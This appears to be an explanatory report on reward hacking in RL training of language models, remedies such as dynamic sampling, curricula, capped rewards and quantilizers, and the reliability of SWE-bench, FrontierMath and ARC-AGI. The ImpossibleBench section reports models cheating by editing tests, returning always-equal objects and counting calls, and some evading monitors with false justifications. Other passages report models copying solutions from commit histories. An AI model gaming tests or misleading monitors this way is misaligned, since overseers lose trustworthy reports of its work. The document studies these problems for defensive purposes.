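| Pass rate on the problem | All eight pass | All eight fail | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% |

When a policy passes 50% of its attempts at the training problems, it learns something from nearly every group of attempts, but at 99% it learns from only about one group in thirteen. Its score levels off partly because the problems now provide little training signal, even if it could still learn from harder ones. In the experiments in *DAPO*, the share of problems on which every attempt passed kept growing during training, so each update depended on fewer problems and became noisier.

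### Discarding uniform groups

The remedy in *DAPO* is *dynamic sampling*, which keeps drawing problems and discards every group whose results are all the same, until it has a full batch of groups with mixed results. Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest of five gains that together raised the score from 30% to 50%. The developers added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

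Discarding groups requires extra computation. At a 99% pass rate, the system has to generate about 13 groups for each one it keeps. The developers argue that the delay can be small, because a few very long answers usually determine how long a batch takes. Their model also reached the same score sooner with the filter than without it.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no such benefit. With eight attempts per problem, dynamic sampling raised the quantity the algorithm maximises but not the model's accuracy, and each training step required more computation. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers to a problem and leave only worse ones to compare. But the published rule keeps or drops all the answers to a problem together, so the two experiments may not have tested the same method.

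The filter discards the hardest problems along with the easiest. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), this biases training towards problems of medium difficulty and may stop a model from improving at the edge of its ability. The paper's method instead varies the number of attempts by problem. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have an 8% chance of including a success, while 64 attempts have a 47% chance.

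Later methods also concentrate on hard problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard problems, which takes fewer than 30 lines of code. SPO, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated to cover work from 2026), keeps a running estimate of the policy's success on each problem and uses it to decide which problems to sample.

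### Steering difficulty towards a target

Instead of discarding problems after the policy has attempted them, a developer can choose problems of suitable difficulty in advance. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, call their version AdaRFT. They first had a 7-billion-parameter maths model attempt every problem 128 times, and scored difficulty from 0 (always solved) to 100 (never solved). At each training step, AdaRFT selects the 1,024 problems closest to a target difficulty T, trains on them and updates the target:

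new T = T + 50 × tanh(2 × (pass rate − 0.5))

The tanh function limits how far the target T can move in one step, and the algorithm keeps T within the range of difficulties in the dataset. If T is 40 and the policy passes 70% of the batch, T rises by 50 × tanh(0.4), or 19 points, to 59. If the policy passes only 30%, T falls to 21.

This amounts to resetting the baseline at every step, but it creates no direct ratchet effect because each update rewards the policy only for passing the current problems.

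Shi and colleagues chose a target pass rate of 50% partly because the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, p(1 − p) for a pass rate p, is highest there. At 99%, the variance is about 4% of its maximum. They present this as an intuition, not a proof that learning is fastest at 50%. But in their test of three targets, 50% gave better accuracy than 20% or 80%.

The experiments compared AdaRFT with ordinary training using PPO, an older algorithm that compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Each training set had 10,000 maths problems. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after 100 steps. The last column shows how many more steps PPO needed to match the accuracy AdaRFT reached at step 60 with the smaller model or step 40 with the larger one.

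| Model | Training problems | AdaRFT | PPO | Extra steps for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Mostly hard | 40.5% | 37.4% | 72% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Evenly spread | 41.1% | 37.2% | 57% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Mostly easy | 39.2% | 38.5% | 27% |
| 7 billion parameters | Mostly hard | 46.8% | 44.2% | 60% |
| 7 billion parameters | Evenly spread | 46.9% | 44.7% | 33% |
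| 7 billion parameters | Mostly easy | 45.9% | 45.1% | 50% |

Shi and colleagues also tested simpler revisions, which did worse. Removing very easy and very hard problems once, before training, was slower than plain PPO in five of the six settings, perhaps because it removed problems that would have become useful later. Raising the difficulty on a fixed schedule was faster than plain PPO in three settings and slower in the other three.

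Each accuracy figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences could be due to chance. The time savings also don't include the work of measuring difficulty, which requires 1.28 million answers for each training set at 128 attempts per problem. Asking GPT-4o to rate the problems takes much less work. A curriculum built on its ratings still beat plain PPO, but by less than one built on measured pass rates.

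### When the bar exceeds honest ability

Neither dynamic sampling nor AdaRFT changes what the checker accepts. This matters most for problems the policy cannot solve legitimately. Suppose the checker has a loophole and one attempt in eight exploits it. Dynamic sampling keeps the group because it contains both passes and failures, and the exploit gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. The seven legitimate attempts, which failed, become less likely. A method that gives extra weight to rare successes would reinforce the exploit even more. AdaRFT would at first select easier problems because of the low pass rate, but once the exploit spread, the rising pass rate would raise the target difficulty again.

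In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often finished models cheat when no honest solution can pass. They took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, and altered the tests to contradict the written task, so any pass shows that the model violated the task. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of one test. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicts an existing one, so that a function might have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also checked that the original correct solution failed the altered tests.

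The instructions told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

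The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any string, so two contradictory tests both passed. Another method was to count how often a test called a function and return a different answer the second time.

Small changes to the set-up could greatly reduce cheating. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on the harder SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models end a task by asking for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss on solvable tasks, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

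Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original task was easier, which complicates the idea that difficulty causes cheating. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may need to understand the code and the task before they can find a shortcut. Raising difficulty may therefore produce less cheating than expected at first, and more as the policy becomes more capable.

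*ImpossibleBench* tests models after training, so it doesn't show how quickly a policy learns to cheat when its training problems are impossible. Its rates are also from 2025. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 suggests that the problem persisted, though METR used different tasks. Developers also can't rely on another model to remove exploits from training. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors, which caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. Some cheating models escaped detection by justifying a wrong change as backward compatibility.

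### Holding a reward at the point where it stops helping

A developer who expects a proxy to fail at high scores can stop rewarding further increases once the score is high. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the score at which further increases begin to reduce quality the *proxy point*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automatic text measures as the true objective.

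As training raised either reward, this average rose and then fell. The proxy points also depended on each other. The best pair of targets for the two rewards together differed from the targets found for each reward alone and gave better results.

Their most successful method trains the policy to stay as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward at its proxy point. Each reward has a weight that rises during training while the reward is below its proxy point and falls while the reward is above it. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the policy to lower the score. This method beat training on a fixed combination of the rewards, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long.

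Quality depended on exactly where the cap was set. With targets 10% too low, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. With targets 10% too high, it optimised the rewards past the point where they were useful, which also lowered quality.

Setting the cap well therefore requires some access to the true objective, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. They needed ten training runs to find the proxy points. A later version searched for them within a single run but still needed access to the true objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model, which required training against that model several times and comparing the results with a gold model. It then used the lowest proxy point found. This cautious choice avoids overoptimisation but probably gives up some real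 improvement.

### Letting the reward level off

A softer cap reduces the reward for each further point without setting a precise cutoff. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reward the policy with the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer its answer to a reference answer. This probability is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of the answer's lead in score. A two-point lead earns 0.38 more than a tie, the next two points add only 0.10, and the reward cannot exceed 1.

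Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. When the raw score was the reward, the proxy score kept rising while the quality of the answers collapsed. After one pass through the data, the trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was only 0.1%, compared with 70.8% when it was trained with the sigmoid reward. Another model judged these comparisons, but in a separate test with 200 examples, two of the researchers preferred the trained model's answers about as often as the automatic judge did.

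A cap that follows recent scores can fail completely. One alternative tested cut off any score more than one standard deviation from the running average, and it won 0.0% of comparisons. This was probably because the average rose as the policy exploited the reward model, which raised the cap too.

The sigmoid reward did little to improve the best model found during training, whereas refitting the reward model did improve it. The sigmoid mainly kept quality high for longer, so the choice of when to stop mattered less. Part of its benefit also seems to come from more stable training rather than a better proxy. PPO depends on a learned prediction of future reward, and very large rewards make that prediction harder to learn. GRPO doesn't use such a prediction, and the sigmoid helped it less.

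### Stopping early

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the sigmoid reward levelled off while quality was still high, so the plateau was a practical signal to stop training. Developers can see the reward curve during training without any extra evaluation. However, this is only an observation from particular experiments, and an unbounded reward may plateau too late or never.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a stopping rule with a guarantee. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time, where they could compute the true reward exactly. Across 30,400 combinations of worlds and rewards, optimising the proxy eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of cases. In the rest, stopping early would not have increased the true reward.

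The paper's explanation is geometric. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The true reward and the proxy each increase steadily in some direction, and the possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. Training moves the point in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. When the point reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along that face. The true reward keeps rising as long as the point's direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction in which the true reward increases, but a turn can take the angle past 90 degrees, and the true reward then falls. Something similar happened in the toy calculation of effort and gaming, where only gaming could increase once real work had reached its limit.

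A developer who doesn't know the true reward, but knows the largest possible angle between it and the proxy, can stop training before any turn that might reduce the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this prevents the true reward from falling. It also did so in their experiments, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward. The rule stops training if continuing could reduce the reward under any true objective within the angle, so it often stops when continuing would have been safe. The angle is also hard to estimate in practice, since the developer has to know how wrong the proxy could be.

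### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting how selective a system can be. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that maximises its winnings on the stock market even if this causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, starts with a trusted source of ordinary actions, such as a record of what human traders do. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

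This limits the harm from actions that the proxy overrates, even if the developer doesn't know which actions are harmful. Narrowing the choice to the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the ordinary source. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one ordinary trading strategy in 100,000 would crash the market, and that these strategies also make the most money.

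| Choice | Average profit percentile | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour (q = 1) | 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 10% (q = 0.1) | 95 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1% (q = 0.01) | 99.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top 0.1% (q = 0.001) | 99.95 | 1 in 100 |
| Most profitable strategy | 100 | Certain |

Going from ordinary behaviour to the top 10% gains 45 percentiles and makes a crash ten times as likely. Going from there to the top 1% gains only 4.5 more percentiles and makes a crash ten times as likely again. A moderate q therefore achieves most of the gain when profits are spread like this. It would achieve much less if a few harmless strategies were extremely profitable, because the quantilizer would rarely pick any one of them.

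The guarantee depends on how safe the source is. If ordinary traders often cause crashes, a limit of 1/q times their harm offers little protection. Risks also add up over repeated choices. With q = 0.01, a thousand independent decisions have a 63% chance of causing at least one crash, compared with about 1% for ordinary behaviour. Choosing q therefore requires a rough idea of how much harm ordinary behaviour does, though not of where the proxy fails.

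A related idea, *satisficing*, is to accept any option that is good enough. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* proposes agents that have no function to maximise. It contrasts them with quantilizers, which still rely on a proxy to rank actions. The difficulty is then in defining "good enough", because a plan can meet a modest target and still do harm that the target doesn't cover.

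### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF also keeps a policy close to trusted behaviour, but it limits the *average* shift in log probability, while a quantilizer limits the increase in each action's probability. A policy can therefore make a few rare answers much more likely while incurring only a small KL penalty. If it gives a 1% chance to a set of answers that the original model would produce one time in a billion, and otherwise behaves as before, the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could produce those answers at most one time in ten million.

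Whether this raises the policy's average proxy score much depends on how badly the proxy overrates such rare answers. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion score is about six standard deviations above the mean, so producing such answers 1% of the time raises the average by only 0.06 standard deviations. Improving all answers a little could raise it by 0.55 standard deviations for the same KL divergence. But if the proxy overrates the rare answers by 10,000 points, the average rises by 100 points, even though 99% of the answers are no better and the rest may be worthless.

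Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed (extreme errors are comparatively common), some policies can get an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can produce arbitrarily large real gains. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, so they did not observe this failure, but it could occur with future rewards.

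A bounded reward removes this risk. Under Fu and colleagues' sigmoid, answers that the policy gives 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to its average reward, however much the reward model overrates them. But a cap cannot correct errors in rewards below it. A pass-or-fail checker's reward is already bounded, yet in *ImpossibleBench* a solution that rewrote the tests passed, just as an honest solution would on an ordinary task.

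## SWE-bench: a coding test corrected, replaced and withdrawn

Developers also rank finished models using programs that check code. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which dates from 2023 and tests whether a model can fix real software problems. OpenAI released a corrected version in 2024 and withdrew its support for it in February 2026. It then recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted that recommendation in July. OpenAI's own models competed on the benchmark throughout.

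### How a model passes

Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub that developers have since resolved. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change to the code, known as a patch.

A patch then gets credit only if it passes every hidden test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others pass both before and after the original developer's fix, and they catch patches that break something else.

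The tests come from the *pull request*, the set of changes the original developer submitted to fix the issue. Reusing them takes little work, but the developer wrote them to check one particular solution, so a different patch can resolve the issue and still fail them.

OpenAI found several faults in the original benchmark. Some tests were too specific, and some issues could reasonably be read in several ways when the tests accepted only one. Other tests could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and in August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. This revision removed bad tasks but did not change the scoring rule.

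Developers began routinely reporting Verified scores when they announced new models. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark independently. Its guide to those runs, *SWE-bench Verified*, mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. In a separate review, Epoch AI called the error rate relatively low.

### Auditing the tasks that models failed

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable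 model or person.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem without using it fails with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One of these came from a pull request that fixed three separate problems in sympy, a mathematics library. The description covers only one of them, and models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had assorted faults.

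The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, and unfair tests are one reason models fail. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but it is already well above Epoch AI's estimate.

OpenAI also looked for *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training. This can happen unintentionally, because the 12 projects are public and many AI developers train models on their code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, recalled the new rule for validating usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

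GPT-5 had the solutions while asking the questions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the worst cases for leaks. The published examples are convincing evidence of contamination, but OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks it affects.

### Solved, memorised and unfair tasks

Three kinds of task can keep a score near 80%. Tasks that every leading model solves legitimately no longer distinguish between models. Memorised tasks add points that reflect only what was in a model's training data. Unfair tasks, whose tests reject correct answers, keep legitimate scores below 100% however good the models become.

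The worst distortion comes from memorised solutions to unfair tasks. If no honest patch can pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, a model that resolves every other task scores 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A weaker model that resolves only 400 of the sound tasks but has memorised solutions to 31 of the faulty ones scores 86.2% and ranks above it. Points beyond 83.6% would come mainly from memorisation, guessing or cheating.

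OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On a test of 500 tasks, they add 6.2 percentage points to the score, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. One of the tasks involves the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter named edit_only that the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought showed that it had learned of the parameter from Django's release notes. Some of the other 30 solutions may have been good guesses.

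A model can also look up the answer, because a project's later history contains the real fix. Epoch AI therefore blocks network access and strips its copies of the code of any history after each original issue.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

Fairer tests alone would not make the score a good measure of useful work, because the tests also accept poor patches. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. Even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed.

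Some of the rejected patches only ignored the project's coding style, while others broke existing code or did not solve the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, since each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

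METR found less evidence of unfair tests than OpenAI did. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. The way each group chose its cases probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI studied tasks that o3 repeatedly failed, while METR's sample of failures could include any task that a weaker model simply got wrong.

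The two groups also applied different standards. OpenAI counted a test as unfair if it rejected working code. METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge a patch, so they could turn down one that worked but was clumsy. If that patch also failed the test, the failure would not count as evidence that the test was unfair. METR's three projects also did not include Django or sympy, which supplied several of OpenAI's examples.

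### New tasks with the same weakness

When OpenAI gave up on Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. OpenAI had found some contamination in Pro, but it was rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also moved its dashboard from Verified to Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes Pro's public set as 731 tasks in four programming languages.

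An online discussion questioning Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, began the day after the recommendation. One contributor audited the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

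OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment on each. In parallel, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. From the two reviews, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, and it retracted its recommendation.

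| Audit | Tasks examined closely | Faulty tasks | Share of those examined | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, by engineers | 138 of 500 | 82 | 59.4% | At least 16.4% |
| Pro, by agents and a researcher | 286 of 731 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| Pro, by engineers | 286 of 731 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

The last column gives the fairest comparison between the two benchmarks. It is still approximate, because OpenAI selected the Verified tasks based on o3's failures and the Pro tasks with a filter for several kinds of fault.

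Weak tests in SWE-bench Pro raise scores by letting incomplete patches pass. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the agent review and about 69 according to the engineers. The other faults are overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, which can make honest solutions fail. If they blocked every honest solution to the tasks they affect, the highest honest score would be about 77% by the agent review's count and 75% by the engineers'. The best model had already scored 80.3%, so either some of these tasks can be solved honestly or the model passed two or three dozen of them by memory, guesswork or copying.

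SWE-bench Pro used harder tasks but still took them and their tests from the history of software projects, so it had the same weakness as its predecessor. OpenAI points out that a test in a pull request checks one specific change, and that issues and patches come out of long conversations between developers, so the description, the code and the tests do not always match.

### Repairing FrontierMath

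Epoch AI found a similar problem in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, and repaired the test instead of abandoning it. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, or sometimes days. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics.

Epoch AI originally had a random sample of FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that on 12 June Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

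Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models score higher on the corrected version, while their ranking is similar. One would expect this if the errors had held all models back about equally. Suppose one model can solve 80% of sound problems and another 60%, and neither gets credit for the faulty 42%. They score 46.4% and 34.8%. If the repaired problems are as hard as the others, the scores become 80% and 60%. The order stays the same, but the gap grows from 11.6 points to 20. Faulty problems can therefore make leading models look closer in ability than they are, which is easy to mistake for a plateau.

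The table sets a record score on the old version beside the top score on the corrected one. The two belong to different models.

| Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Old | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 87% | 88% |

The old scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The step from 38% to 88% combines a newer model with a repaired test, and separating the two effects would require scores for the same models on both versions. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 of the corrected version. Its comparison of the two models is sound because both were tested on the same version.

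Epoch AI changed even the old version while it was in use. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it raised the models' token budget tenfold in November 2025, because more and more models were running out, and reran only a selection of strong recent ones. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems and adjusted the affected scores. In February 2026 it also upgraded the software that runs the models on Verified and changed the environments and token limits, and scores improved significantly. Its default graph for Verified now leaves out results from before the upgrade.

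### A competitor as the judge

OpenAI created Verified, competed on it, found it faulty and recommended a successor that it later rejected. It had a commercial interest in each decision. According to METR, Anthropic's models had led on Verified for most of its history before OpenAI retired it. OpenAI's February audit also covered only tasks that models often failed. Correcting such tasks tends to raise scores, whereas METR's check of patches that had passed lowered them.

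This does not show that self-interest decided the outcome, and some of OpenAI's conduct suggests otherwise. It published evidence that its own GPT-5.2 had memorised solutions, and it admitted within five months that its advice on Pro had been wrong. Its audit of Pro also counted weak tests, which inflate models' scores.

The argument for letting developers do this work is that they have the resources and access. OpenAI could run o3 on the tasks 64 times, pay for several rounds of expert review and read the chain of thought in which GPT-5.2 recalled Django's release notes. Independent auditors also did not necessarily do better. Epoch AI had no model in the ranking, but its early error estimates for both Verified and FrontierMath were much too low. More intensive reviews later found more errors, and AI systems did much of the checking in both the Pro audit and the second FrontierMath review.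 OpenAI says checks this thorough used to be too costly or impractical at scale.

An independent steward has no stake in which model a revision favours. It can keep old versions on record and rerun earlier models, as Epoch AI has done for some. A developer can stop reporting a score, and its rivals must then either do the same or defend a test with a bad reputation. The evidence here favours having developers supply logs and report suspected faults, while someone without a competing model decides what to change.

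Stewards need money, however, and it may come from the companies they evaluate. OpenAI funded FrontierMath. Epoch AI disclosed that, for the old version, OpenAI had exclusive access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch held back the remaining solutions in Tiers 1–3 and the remaining problems and solutions in Tier 4, which makes it possible to check whether this access helped. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

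Keeping problems secret protects them from contamination, but it also stops outsiders from checking them for errors. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online post, points out that FrontierMath's first public example problem made no sense as stated and that apparently nobody had reported this. The problem's author agreed, and Epoch corrected it. If readers overlooked an error in a published problem, errors in hidden ones could easily have lasted longer.

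### Coding tests after the retraction

When OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro, it called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models, but it named no successor. In February it had pointed to GDPval, for which experts in various fields write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. This approach avoids public solutions and rigid tests, but it costs much more.

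Pro also remained in use, since OpenAI could not close it. In September 2026 the software vendor Morph listed a top score of 61.5% on Scale AI's leaderboard, for which Scale AI runs models under standard conditions, and 89.9% in a collection of scores reported by developers. The two scores come from different models, so the gap is not a measure of inflation alone. But if the 89.9% refers to the public tasks, the model must have passed more than half of the tasks with faults that penalize honest solutions.

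Other coding tests measure different kinds of work. Tessl describes Terminal-Bench as a test of models in real command-line environments. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that designers have to give up at least one convenience of older benchmarks, such as short tasks or easy grading. It suggests having a model write a C compiler, the program that turns C code into machine instructions, and comparing it with the ones people use. It also suggests scoring how much a model can speed up existing programs. Such a test has no fixed maximum, so a model that matches the human record can still improve its score.

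In mathematics, Epoch AI has tried to rule out memorised answers from the start. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 problems that were all unsolved in August 2026, so a model trained only on earlier data cannot have memorised a solution. Epoch expects solutions to enter training data eventually. It can then exclude the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest, though each comparison will use fewer problems as more are solved.

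## ARC-AGI: a reasoning test rebuilt each time it was solved

The ARC-AGI tests are also meant to make memorised answers useless, but they use puzzles that ordinary people can solve. François Chollet designed the original, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019, and it has been rebuilt twice since. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and a yearly competition.

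The series is meant to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. The paper calls the remaining gap between AI and humans a moving target, so the foundation expects to replace each version as models improve.

### From grids to games

A task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid contains several outlines, and in the second, yellow fills every closed outline. Each task follows its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. People need about 30 seconds per task.

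This was hard for AI systems for five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with models that kept training during the test. Shortly afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did very well on another hidden set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second version, gives that year's progress as the reason for a harder test.

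ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids, but its tasks require several steps of reasoning, and some use symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to work out. In a made-up example, a key in one corner pairs each shape with a colour, and the test-taker has to recognise the key, recolour the matching shapes and slide each one to an edge. People need about 300 seconds per task, ten times as long as on the previous version.

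Both versions give the test-taker all the information at the start. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out for themselves how to play and how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most five keys, an undo action and a click. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and players learn what these do only by making moves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the previous year's competition, calls the switch to games the first major change of format since 2019.

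ARC-AGI-2 therefore mostly replaced the items with harder ones, while ARC-AGI-3 also changed what the score measures.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' servers, so each test sends the games to the developer, with a small risk that they leak into training data. The other 55 games are fully private and used for the competition, and only a few partners have access to them.

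Hiding the test tasks stops developers from training on them, but not from training on millions of similar tasks. A developer can ask a model to invent new tasks in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, and then train the model on the reasoning that worked. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, the model will have practised nearly everything in the test.

The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. It therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. It also kept most of the games hidden. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one.

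The official leaderboard excludes results on the public games. To show how little these results prove, the foundation released software that scores 100% on the games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize also describes the work of a competition entrant who found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score.

### Scoring by the number of moves

The grid puzzles were either right or wrong. In ARC-AGI-3, the score also depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people:

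level score = (human baseline / AI's actions)²

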